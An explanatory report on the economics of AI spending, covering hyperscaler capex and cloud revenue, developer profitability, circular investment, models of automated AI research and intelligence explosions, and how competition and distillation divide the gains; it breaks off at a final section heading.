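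Growth in total cloud revenue is only a rough indicator of growth in AI revenue, because much of the $278 billion that Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses took in during 2025 came from companies renting ordinary servers and storage. The AI developers' accounts give a useful but partial view of that AI revenue. About half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025, or roughly $17 billion, went to Microsoft. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure across several suppliers in the first nine months of 2026.

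If the three cloud businesses grow 34% in 2026, as market forecasts assume, and keep their 2025 margin of about 48% before depreciation and tax, they would generate about $177 billion of cash before tax. Their parent companies plan to spend $585–595 billion on capex that year, of which at least $350 billion is probably for AI. Cloud customers would therefore pay for at most half of the AI build-out, and the parent companies would have to cover the rest from advertising, retail and software profits, or by borrowing.

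A gap like this is normal in a building boom, since most of a data center's cost comes before it earns anything. But it means the hyperscalers, unlike Anthropic, can't yet cite positive cash flow as a sign that the spending is paying off. Anthropic's free cash flow looks good partly because its suppliers buy the chips.

### Profitable models, unprofitable companies

A developer can lose money every year even if every model it releases earns back its training cost, because each year it collects revenue from one model while paying to train the next, which usually costs much more.

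A hypothetical developer trains one model a year and sells it the following year. Each model brings in three times what it cost to train. Serving customers costs a third of that revenue, so each model earns back twice its training cost. Each new model costs four times as much to train as the one before. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Model on sale | Revenue | Cost of serving customers | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
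| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | 0 | 0 | 1 (model A) | −1 |
| 2 | A | 3 | 1 | 4 (model B) | −2 |
| 3 | B | 12 | 4 | 16 (model C) | −8 |
| 4 | C | 48 | 16 | 64 (model D) | −32 |

Model A cost $1 billion to train and earned $2 billion after serving costs, a profit of $1 billion. Model B made $4 billion and model C made $16 billion, yet the company's losses grow every year.

Each model earns twice its training cost, but the next model costs four times as much to train, so the company loses money. It makes a profit in any year when the first multiple is larger than the second. If model D cost $16 billion to train, the same as model C, the company would make a $16 billion profit in year 4 and more than recover its earlier losses.

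So a loss at a fast-growing developer doesn't prove that its products are unprofitable. But this argument depends on assumptions about each model's profit that are easy to get wrong, such as how long the model sells. If a competitor released something better and model C sold for only half the year, it would earn $16 billion after serving costs, exactly what it cost to train. This is a serious risk. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old.

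The answer also depends on what counts as the cost of a model. If the experiments leading up to the final training run, including the failures, cost as much as the run itself, every model in the example would only break even.

The developer's most recent model is always its largest investment. By the end of year 4, the developer has made $21 billion on its first three models and put $64 billion into the fourth, model D. If model D fails to sell, the $21 billion covers only a third of the loss.

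Anthropic's second quarter shows that a developer can, at least for a while, earn enough from its existing models to cover the cost of serving customers and of that quarter's research. Its revenue exceeded those costs by $974 million, as revenue grew 144% and compute costs grew about 64%. In the third quarter, the adjusted operating margin fell by four percentage points because compute costs grew faster than revenue, at 78% compared with 47%.

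### Is the revenue circular?

Several companies that sell compute to AI developers also invest in them. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and has an option to invest up to $5 billion more. It also offers Anthropic a credit line that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Google is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers, and Microsoft both invests in OpenAI and sells it compute.

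Critics worry that some of the industry's revenue is the same money going around in a circle. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends it all on renting the cloud company's servers, the cloud company reports $10 billion of AI revenue even though no outside customer has paid for anything. The cloud company has in effect traded the use of its servers for shares, which are worth something only if the developer finds paying customers.

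OpenAI's 2025 accounts fit this description fairly well. Its costs exceeded its revenue by about $21 billion, so it needed new money from investors to pay its bills, and about half of its total costs went to Microsoft. However, not all of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was circular, since customers paid OpenAI $13 billion and Microsoft was only one of its investors.

Anthropic was in the same position in 2025. In the first nine months of that year, its revenue was $2.5 billion and its compute cost $4.4 billion. In the same months of 2026, its customers paid it $33.2 billion and its compute cost $18.8 billion. This left $14.4 billion after compute costs, so Anthropic no longer needed its suppliers' investments to pay for the compute it was using, though those investments may have helped it sign larger contracts.

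Some of a developer's revenue could also come from its own investors. Two of OpenAI's investors, Microsoft and SoftBank, provided $1.17 billion of its 2025 revenue, about 9%. Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026) wrote that Amazon and Google were Anthropic's largest investors and also its "largest revenue counterparties". This is probably less circular than it sounds, because both companies resell Claude through their cloud platforms, and the businesses that use it there are outside customers. Even if all five of Anthropic's largest customers were investors buying for themselves, 79% of its third-quarter revenue would have come from others.

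A milder version of the worry is harder to dismiss, because some of Anthropic's customers are young software companies that build their products on Claude, and such companies often spend investors' money before they earn their own. If investors lost interest in AI, those customers would cut back just as AI developers found it harder to raise money. Their spending is a limited part of total revenue, though probably not a trivial one, because the 40 million small customers and the large established firms also pay for AI.

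### How far the growth goes toward payback

Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run-rate revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Adding OpenAI's $40 billion from August puts their combined rate at more than $120 billion a year. Repaying the AI part of the four largest spenders' 2026 capex would take about $190–235 billion in annual revenue if half of that revenue reached the owners of the chips and buildings. Anthropic's accounts suggest that the share is lower for a developer's sales. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each revenue dollar on compute in the third quarter, and if its suppliers keep 48% of that to cover their capital costs, only about 28 cents reaches those owners. At that share, the required revenue rises to roughly $340–420 billion a year.

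The two developers don't have to earn all of this themselves, because many of the chips serve other companies or improve advertising. Still, current revenue falls well short of what a single year of spending requires, so payback depends on further growth.

That growth has slowed. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose 38% in two months, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, then another 23% over the next three months. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, considers the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances, and says demand for its coding tools may be close to saturation. Mowshowitz gives more weight to competition, arguing that Anthropic's models had a weak quarter relative to OpenAI's, and expects growth to pick up again.

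If customers are moving from Anthropic to OpenAI, total demand may be growing as fast as before. OpenAI's 35% jump over the summer at least partly supports this explanation. Saturation, which a few months of revenue data can't rule out, would be much worse for the industry because every developer sells coding tools to many of the same customers.

Anthropic doesn't need to repeat its early 2026 growth to keep up with its near-term bills. It has already committed to $69.8 billion of compute and other purchases for the twelve months from October 2026. If its revenue kept rising by $5.4 billion a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, it would collect about $122 billion over that period. That would keep the ratio of revenue to compute close to 1.7, unless Anthropic bought much more compute than it has committed to. With no growth, it would collect $68 billion, which would not cover the commitments.

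## How could compute repay its cost by automating AI research?

Besides earning revenue from AI products, chips can repay their cost through a capability return, in the form of better models and more research from each chip. The process is a loop, often called recursive self-improvement:

1. The developer runs many copies of a model as researchers, which propose ideas, write code and interpret results. This uses inference compute.
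2. The AI researchers test their ideas in experiments, which use research compute.
3. Some of the experiments lead to better algorithms or better training data.
4. With these improvements, the same chips can run more copies of the model, or a more capable one.
5. The larger or more capable workforce goes back to step 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that software improvements double the AI work a chip can do about every six months. At that rate, chips that can run 10,000 AI researchers today could run 20,000 in six months and 40,000 in a year, without any new hardware.

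More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, though, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which helped a good deal but works only once. The loop speeds up only if the research workforce grows faster than ideas become harder to find.

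### A model of the loop

The standard way to compare these two forces comes from economists' models of research in the whole economy. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful work a chip does with current algorithms, and let R be research effort. Leaving out a constant,

growth rate of A = A^(−b) × R^l

The exponent b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If b is 1, doubling software efficiency halves the growth rate that the same research effort produces. The exponent l measures how much additional effort helps. If l is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the growth rate, for instance because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The ratio l/b, called the returns to research effort or r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

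When AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, research effort rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the formula gives a growth rate of A^(l − b), which increases with A if l is larger than b, or equivalently if r is above 1. If r is below 1, each improvement still helps, but growth slows down.

The table works through two cases with b = 1, assuming that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

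| | l = 1.2, so r = 1.2 | l = 0.7, so r = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.23 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 39 months |
| Time for ten doublings, about a 1,000-fold gain | 35 months | 15 years |

With r at 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that efficiency in the model reaches infinity after about 46 months. No real process does that, so the formula must fail before then. Even if it fails fairly early, the developer could get many years of ordinary progress in two or three years. People call this a software intelligence explosion because better software causes the acceleration without new hardware.

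How quickly the doubling times shorten depends on l and b separately. Many economists would reject an l above 1. With l = 0.6 and b = 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from past progress. If software efficiency has grown at a steady rate, research effort must have grown just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

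Tadepalli's central estimates are that efficiency doubles about 1.33 times a year and research staff 1.24 times, and the ratio of the two gives an r of 1.07. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r separately for language models and computer vision. The table also includes other published estimates that Tadepalli collected.

| Basis of the estimate | Central estimate of r | Range |
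| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, a separate estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Several areas of AI software (Forethought) | none given | 1–4 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most ranges include values both above and below 1. The ranges also leave out some uncertainty, because the estimates depend on what counts as research effort. For language models, Ho and Whitfill counted published papers on language processing and deep learning. This count misses ideas from other fields, such as a method of connecting a network's layers that came to language models from computer vision.

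Another measure combines OpenAI's staff with its compute. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency 3-fold. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, these figures give an r of about 0.96, compared with 1.89 from counting papers. Two reasonable measures of the same field therefore give values of r on opposite sides of the threshold.

All these estimates assume that AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, the loop also depends on how much a better model helps them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r is 1, that doubling must also double research effort to keep growth steady, so each point has to add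 about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had raised its research effort by 15%. The paper's rough estimate of the actual gain since early 2025 is about 9% per point.

### Experiments also need chips

An idea for a better training method is of little use until someone tests it, and testing it takes chips. The simple model leaves out this constraint because it assumes that AI researchers can replace everything else research needs. If the number of AI researchers grew a hundredfold while the computing power for experiments stayed the same, most of them might be waiting to run one.

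Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that converts inputs into output. A common one has a constant elasticity of substitution, written here as s:

research effort = (w × K^p + (1 − w) × L^p)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/s

K is research compute, L is labor (human or AI), and w is the weight on compute. When s is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a developer short of chips can compensate with more labor, for example by designing better experiments. When s is below 1, they are complements, and each becomes less useful without more of the other.

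When compute and labor are complements, p is negative, so L^p shrinks toward zero as labor grows, and research effort approaches a maximum of w^(1/p) × K. The table starts with one unit of each input and a weight of one half, then adds labor while keeping compute fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the research | 2.0 times | 2 times |
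| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 6 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) illustrates the argument with an elasticity of 0.83, which gives a maximum speedup of about 30-fold. That would be a very large speedup, but by the formula above, reaching even half of the maximum research effort would require about 14,000 times the original labor.

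The condition for an explosion depends on how easily labor can substitute for compute in research. If the two are substitutes, r still has to exceed 1. If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's weight has to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of research spending at about two-thirds, which leaves a third for labor, so r would have to exceed 3. None of their central estimates of r is that high. If labor and compute are complements, no value of r is high enough as long as ideas keep getting harder to find.

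Better algorithms may offer a way around the bottleneck. Forethought points out that they have historically also reduced the compute that experiments need. If an improvement doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments the same chips can run, total research effort doubles, no matter how poorly one input substitutes for the other. The condition for an explosion is then r > 1 again.

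Automating AI research can repay its cost only if small experiments still show what works in large models. Some methods look good in small models and fail in large ones, so a developer may have to test them close to the size of its newest model. If it also uses every gain in efficiency to train more capable models, each test takes the same share of its compute as before, so it can't run any more of them.

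### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from how AI developers' purchases responded to prices. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If developers buy much more computing per researcher when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, computing and researchers are probably substitutes.

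The paper estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute in two ways. With raw computing power as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that labor can easily replace compute. With the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

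The same purchases can support two different estimates of the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers. In a hypothetical case, the price of computing falls tenfold, wages stay the same and a developer buys 100 times as much computing per researcher. If the estimate is based on the amount of computing, the elasticity is 2, because a tenfold change in relative prices produced a hundredfold change in relative quantities. Meanwhile, the newest models need 100 times as much computing to train as earlier ones did, so an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much as before. The developer still runs just as many per researcher, so an estimate based on the number of these experiments gives an elasticity of zero.

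The near-frontier version has one advantage, because adding the size of the newest models to the calculation completely changes the answer. That shouldn't happen if raw computing power is the right measure.

But the data behind this version are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That implies the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio was constant, but could badly distort the result if it changed over the years. Even the 2024 figure is uncertain, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

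The study gives some reason to worry about a compute bottleneck, but it doesn't establish how severe one would be. Research would double with an elasticity of 0.5 and increase 32-fold with an elasticity of 0.83, and 27 observations of this quality aren't enough to distinguish between the two values.

### Tasks that AI can't do

Human work can also limit the loop if AI is good at some parts of research and poor at others. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on three things:

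- the share of research tasks it can do
- how productive it is at those tasks
- how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the whole project

Jones works through cases where machines account for a third of research spending and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The table shows the maximum immediate speedup if AI becomes infinitely productive at the tasks it does. The row for 50% uses the same formula.

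| What AI does | Largest speedup per dollar |
| --- | --- |
| Half of the tasks machines already do | 1.44 times |
| All the tasks machines already do | 2.25 times |
| Those tasks plus 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| Those tasks plus 50% of human tasks | 9 times |
| Those tasks plus 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

Under these assumptions, AI must automate slightly more than half of human tasks to produce a tenfold speedup, no matter how productive it is. Beyond that point, automating more tasks greatly reduces how productive it has to be. AI needs to be roughly 100 times as productive as current machines if it automates 60% of human tasks, but only about ten times as productive if it automates 80%.

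The evidence for an elasticity around 0.5 comes from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found bottlenecks in all of them. That study measured how researchers' contributions combine within a team, and AI might combine with people differently. Jones also gives the more intuitive example that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

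AI research could be easier to speed up than most science because much of it is programming and analysis. But it also requires expensive experiments. If compute is two-thirds of the cost, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, Jones's formula limits the speedup from free and unlimited AI labor to 2.25 times, even if the developer spends all its salary savings on chips. The limit would be considerably higher if labor could replace compute more easily, meaning an elasticity of substitution closer to 1.

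Jones calculates the immediate jump in research speed. Tadepalli adds the effect of the improved AI doing further research. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI both to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough and to become more efficient at the tasks it already does.

To keep speeding up research, AI has to take over more tasks and also use chips more efficiently. Automating more tasks isn't enough because the same chips have to do all of them. If a company's chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers and it also employs 100 people, its total effort can't exceed that of 1,100 researchers, however many tasks AI learns to do. Efficiency gains alone eventually stop speeding up research because the work that only people can do becomes the bottleneck.

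Tadepalli estimates that AI is taking over tasks fast enough, with returns of 3.45 against a threshold of 1. Efficiency is much closer to the threshold, at 1.07 (see the earlier table). In 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out experimental compute, which makes an explosion look easier. It also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes far better than people at choosing research directions, which would make an explosion more likely.

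### Algorithms that help only at large scale

Another objection is that much of the growth in software efficiency used to calculate r may come from larger training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues this on the grounds that some algorithms help far more at large scale than at small scale.

Its main example compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing for the same performance, and at 3 × 10^16 operations it needed 26 times less. Extending the trend for modern transformers to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, mostly from two changes. The result is only suggestive, because the largest experiments used about 10^18 operations.

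If most past gains worked like this, estimates of r could be far too high. A developer that discovers a method and then trains models a thousand times larger will record a huge improvement in its algorithms, though much of it came from buying chips. A loop on fixed hardware would lack that source of improvement. Tadepalli cites a breakdown of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold did not depend on scale. Dividing the yearly growth from that 2.6-fold gain by the growth in research staff gives an r of only about 0.1.

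Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the bias exists but argues that it is probably small, because AI companies likely measure their progress every few months. The reasoning is easiest to follow with Davidson's invented numbers, which use a gap of one year:

- In 2025, a company trains its best model with 10^25 operations. In 2026, it uses 3 × 10^25 operations and better algorithms.
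- Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations. The usual calculation divides this by 3 × 10^25 and finds a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency.
- To remove the effect of the larger training run, the company tests the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale. The old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that result, so the gain at a fixed scale is 2.5-fold.

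The gap is small because compute only tripled between the two models. If the company compares its algorithms again in 2027, both the old and new versions will include any method it discovered in 2025, so the comparison won't count the further benefit that method gains from larger training runs. A study that compares a 2012 algorithm with a 2023 one counts all of that benefit.

Davidson's argument is a good reason to reject an r of 0.1, but a small correction could still matter. Correcting 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold reduces the measured growth rate, and therefore r, by about a quarter. An r of 1.2 would become 0.91, enough to turn an explosion into a slowdown. The argument also relies on Davidson's guess about how companies measure progress internally. Some published estimates of r use data covering many years, so their bias could be larger.

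Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason why past gains might understate what is possible on fixed hardware. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If chips were scarce, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small training runs, as university researchers already do. Epoch AI is less optimistic because it thinks someone would probably have found such methods already if they were easy to find. It adds that the objection may apply less to progress from better training data, which AI might produce without larger training runs.

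### When more chips raise the payoff

Whether buying chips helps depends on what is limiting research. The table shows the effect of doubling a developer's chips once, using the two values of r from the earlier example and keeping b at 1.

| Situation | Effect of doubling the chips |
| --- | --- |
| AI does all the research, experiments don't limit it, r = 1.2 | Progress is 2.3 times as fast, and ten doublings of efficiency take 15 months instead of 35 |
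| AI does all the research, experiments don't limit it, r = 0.7 | Software efficiency eventually becomes about 5 times what it would have been |
| AI does all the research, experiments limit it, r = 0.7 | Software efficiency eventually becomes about 1.6 times what it would have been |
| Human tasks limit research | Almost no change |

When r is above 1 and experiments don't hold research back, progress accelerates with or without the extra chips, but sooner with them. The number of chips doesn't affect r, so more spending can't turn a loop that slows down into one that speeds up by itself. Still, being 20 months ahead could be worth a great deal to a developer in a close race. The real gain would be smaller than the figure in the table, because the model puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. In practice, experiments take time to finish, some discoveries depend on earlier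 ones, and training a new AI model can take months.

In the r = 0.7 case without a bottleneck, the loop never explodes, but buying chips still has a large effect because each improvement in software also makes the new chips more productive. After five years, software would be about 3.3 times as efficient as it would have been without the purchase, and the advantage would keep growing toward 5 times. A capability return therefore doesn't require an intelligence explosion, though whether it covers the cost of the chips depends on what the better software is worth.

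When experiments limit research, chips are still useful, but the developer has to keep buying more of them. With r at 1, tripling software efficiency each year requires tripling research compute each year. With r at 0.7, research compute has to grow almost fivefold a year. Automating research would then save on researchers' salaries without reducing the need for capital spending, and might well increase it. Algorithms that work best at large scale also add to that need, because they make larger training runs more valuable.

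More chips help least when people still do essential parts of the work or when the AI systems doing the research have run out of good ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements early on but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' improvements cost an estimated $2,500 or so for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. This was a single task, and newer models may get further before they stall. But a developer whose agents have stalled would gain more from a better model than from running more copies of the one it has.

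Product revenue can strengthen the loop by paying for more chips, which help the developer build better models and earn more revenue. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that the combination can produce explosive growth if it is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years when software research is fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors is automated. Like the infinite efficiency in the earlier example, this can't literally happen. But if the loop works this way, a developer with strong product sales could keep research accelerating even if its software improvements were too weak to do so on fixed hardware.

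## What would automated research be worth, and who would collect it?

If automated research produces far better AI, its value to society is the additional goods and services people will have as a result. Investors care about the part that reaches them as profit, which could be most of that value or almost none.

### What AI investment could be worth to society

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) simulates the world economy to estimate how much investment in AI would be worthwhile. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better hardware and algorithms. Both add to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. Part of the effective compute trains models, and models with more training can do a larger share of the tasks people now do for pay. The rest runs "digital workers" on those tasks. Their work raises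 total output, some of which pays for more chips and research.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) models a planner who makes all investment decisions to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Under the default assumptions, the planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. Actual spending in 2026 is about $1 trillion.

The planner invests so much because full automation would be so valuable. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If full automation were worth that much a year, having it six months sooner would be worth $25 trillion. This comparison is rough, since moving wages from workers to the owners of AI doesn't make society richer. Society gains from the output that digital workers add to what people can produce.

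The result depends heavily on the assumption that enough effective compute can eventually automate any task. Potlogea and Ho tested a version in which investors saw a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, and ignored most of the benefits their research brings to others. The best level of investment fell to about 15% of world output, still many times the actual level. The *GATE* paper adds that it is very uncertain how much compute full automation would take and how much it would cost to expand chip production quickly.

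Epoch AI doesn't recommend treating GATE's outputs as forecasts. It called an earlier default result, 20% of world output, unrealistic. Potlogea and Ho also call the model's 23% economic growth for 2027 unrealistic. GATE leaves out the robots that AI would need for physical work and the possibility that training data runs short, which makes it too optimistic. It also leaves out progress in other technologies, which makes it too pessimistic.

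For investors, GATE's most important omission is a market with competing companies, prices and profits. Potlogea and Ho found that letting research benefits leak to others barely changed investment in 2025, but their test covers only research spending, not the possibility that customers keep most of the value of the work that chips do.

A model that assumes more modest effects from AI gives much lower numbers. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) assumes AI's effect on growth instead of deriving it from computing power. If AI resembles earlier information technology, the best level of AI investment in 2100 is 3.3–3.7% of output, depending on climate policy. If it resembles a new industrial revolution, the range is 5.1–12.7%. GATE is therefore a good argument that spending is too low if full automation is within reach, but it can't establish whether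 full automation is within reach.

### Train once, run many copies

A company that trains a worker has one trained worker. A developer that trains a model can run as many copies as its chips allow, so it can afford to spend far more on training. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns, meaning that twice the chips produce more than twice the output. The argument uses a simple formula:

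output = constant × I × T^c

I is the computing used to run the model, and T is the computing used to train it. The exponent c measures how well training computing substitutes for running computing. If c is 1, a model trained with ten times the computing needs a tenth as much to run when doing the same work. Epoch AI thinks c is around 1, though with a lot of uncertainty.

A developer with twice the chips can train its model with twice the compute and run twice as many copies of it. Its output then rises fourfold if c is 1, or 2.8-fold if c is 0.5. These gains can't continue indefinitely, because training compute and running compute usually substitute for each other only over a few factors of ten.

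Increasing returns should help large developers, since their cost per unit of work falls as they grow, but don't guarantee more revenue. Suppose a developer doubles its chips and can then do four times as much AI work. If the price of that work falls to a quarter of what it was, the developer's revenue stays the same, and it has twice as many chips to pay for.

### Do better algorithms reduce the need for chips?

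An algorithm that halves the computing needed for a task could reduce spending on chips or increase it. If customers respond by using AI three times as much, total spending rises by half. If they use it only 1.5 times as much, spending falls by a quarter.

Epoch AI expects spending on AI computing to rise as algorithms improve, for two reasons. With better algorithms, the same computing produces a better model, so a large training run is more rewarding. Better algorithms also make AI cheaper relative to other inputs such as human labor, so companies that can substitute one for the other will buy more AI. Spending has grown more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because investors might have spent as much for other reasons.

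Computers' share of US output rose to about 1% by 2000 as they became cheaper, then fell even though prices kept dropping, probably because most people who wanted a computer had one. AI could follow the same path if it remains a tool for a limited set of tasks. If it could do all human work, businesses would have reason to spend up to about what they now spend on wages, which is roughly 60% of US output. Spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6% of output in early 2025.

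### Who collects the gain

Suppose an AI system does a piece of work worth $100 to a customer, using chips that would normally rent for $3. The table shows how competition could divide the $100.

| Situation | Customer | Developer | Chip owners and suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One developer has the model, and chips are plentiful | $10 | $87 | $3 |
| Several developers have equally good models, and chips are plentiful | $97 | $0 | $3 |
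| Several developers have equally good models, and chips are scarce | $10 | $0 | $90 |

The value to society is nearly the same in each case, but the developer collects most of that value only if it has something its competitors lack. In the last case, developers bid up the rent on chips until they keep none of the value.

AI developers' leads over competitors are short at present. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* tracks sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers can switch models by changing one line of code. A frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks and falls 96% in a year, and competitors' newer models take about four-fifths of the lost share. Its revenue in dollars stays about the same only because the whole market grows roughly twelvefold in that time. Large companies probably switch more slowly than these buyers.

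The same data suggest that the race is better for society than for developers. For every $4 of benefit that a better model gives buyers for free, competitors lose about $3. A developer ignores both amounts when deciding what to spend, so it invests too little from society's point of view, at least if developers don't change their strategies in response.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what developers can charge. Epoch AI found that the best ones trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity skills in October, and *How far behind are open models* reports eight to ten months on tests with unpublished questions. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which the gap opens when a leading developer discovers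 a new technique and closes as the others copy it.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that cheaper models put a ceiling on prices. They compare MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model that costs $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6, which costs $25. But Anthropic earned $17 billion in one quarter despite such alternatives, so the ceiling must be fairly loose for work where quality matters, though it is tighter for routine work. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes a software executive who saw open-weight use surge because flagship models were "too expensive".

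*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score was falling five- to tenfold a year. But *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that quality-adjusted prices didn't fall between January and July 2026. That conflicts with Phillips's finding of a steep fall during 2026, perhaps because the two findings cover different models and months. The chip shortage could explain a pause in the decline if it gave developers less reason to compete on price.

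### How much a competitor can copy

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling American models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

The data needed to distill a model can be very cheap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. At $25 per million tokens, they would cost $100,000. The distilled model loses some ability, especially if it is small. On a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model that uses about as many parameters per token scored 62.1%, and a much smaller one scored 33.8%.

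Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer match a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Competitors still need their own chips and trial-and-error training. A leader can also refuse to sell its best model so that nobody else can train on its outputs, but it would then need to make up the lost sales by using the model in its own research or businesses.

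Automated research could extend a developer's lead even if competitors copy everything it releases, because a developer with more chips and a better model can run more AI researchers. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect competition to squeeze developers' margins and most of the gain to go to others, but they accept this kind of self-improvement as a possible exception. How much longer the lead becomes depends on the returns to research effort, and the estimates in the previous section differ on whether progress would speed up or slow down.

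### Chips, customers and governments

A lead over competitors in model quality is worth less if chips are scarce. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite projections that AI's share of the output of one of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, will rise from 9% in 2025 to 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. They think Nvidia and TSMC have been charging less than buyers would pay, to build a larger market. If so, companies with long-term contracts collect some of the benefit of the shortage. A developer that needs more computing capacity than its contracts provide may have to take expensive short-term rentals, as Anthropic has.

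Companies that know how to use AI may keep a good share too. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect most of the difficulty to come from reorganizing work, winning over staff and dealing with legal requirements. The US government, for instance, spent $27 billion from 2009 to digitize hospital records, and more than a decade later doctors were spending about half their day completing them. This argument would weaken if AI could do whole jobs or run the reorganization itself.

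Governments could also change how the gains are divided. A 50% tax on AI profits would double the pre-tax profit investors need. Potlogea and Ho list fear of such taxes and of limits on AI use among the possible reasons companies invest less than the level recommended in GATE. Restrictions on distillation or open-weight models could instead raise developers' profits by giving them more time before competitors catch up.

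### The 2% benchmark

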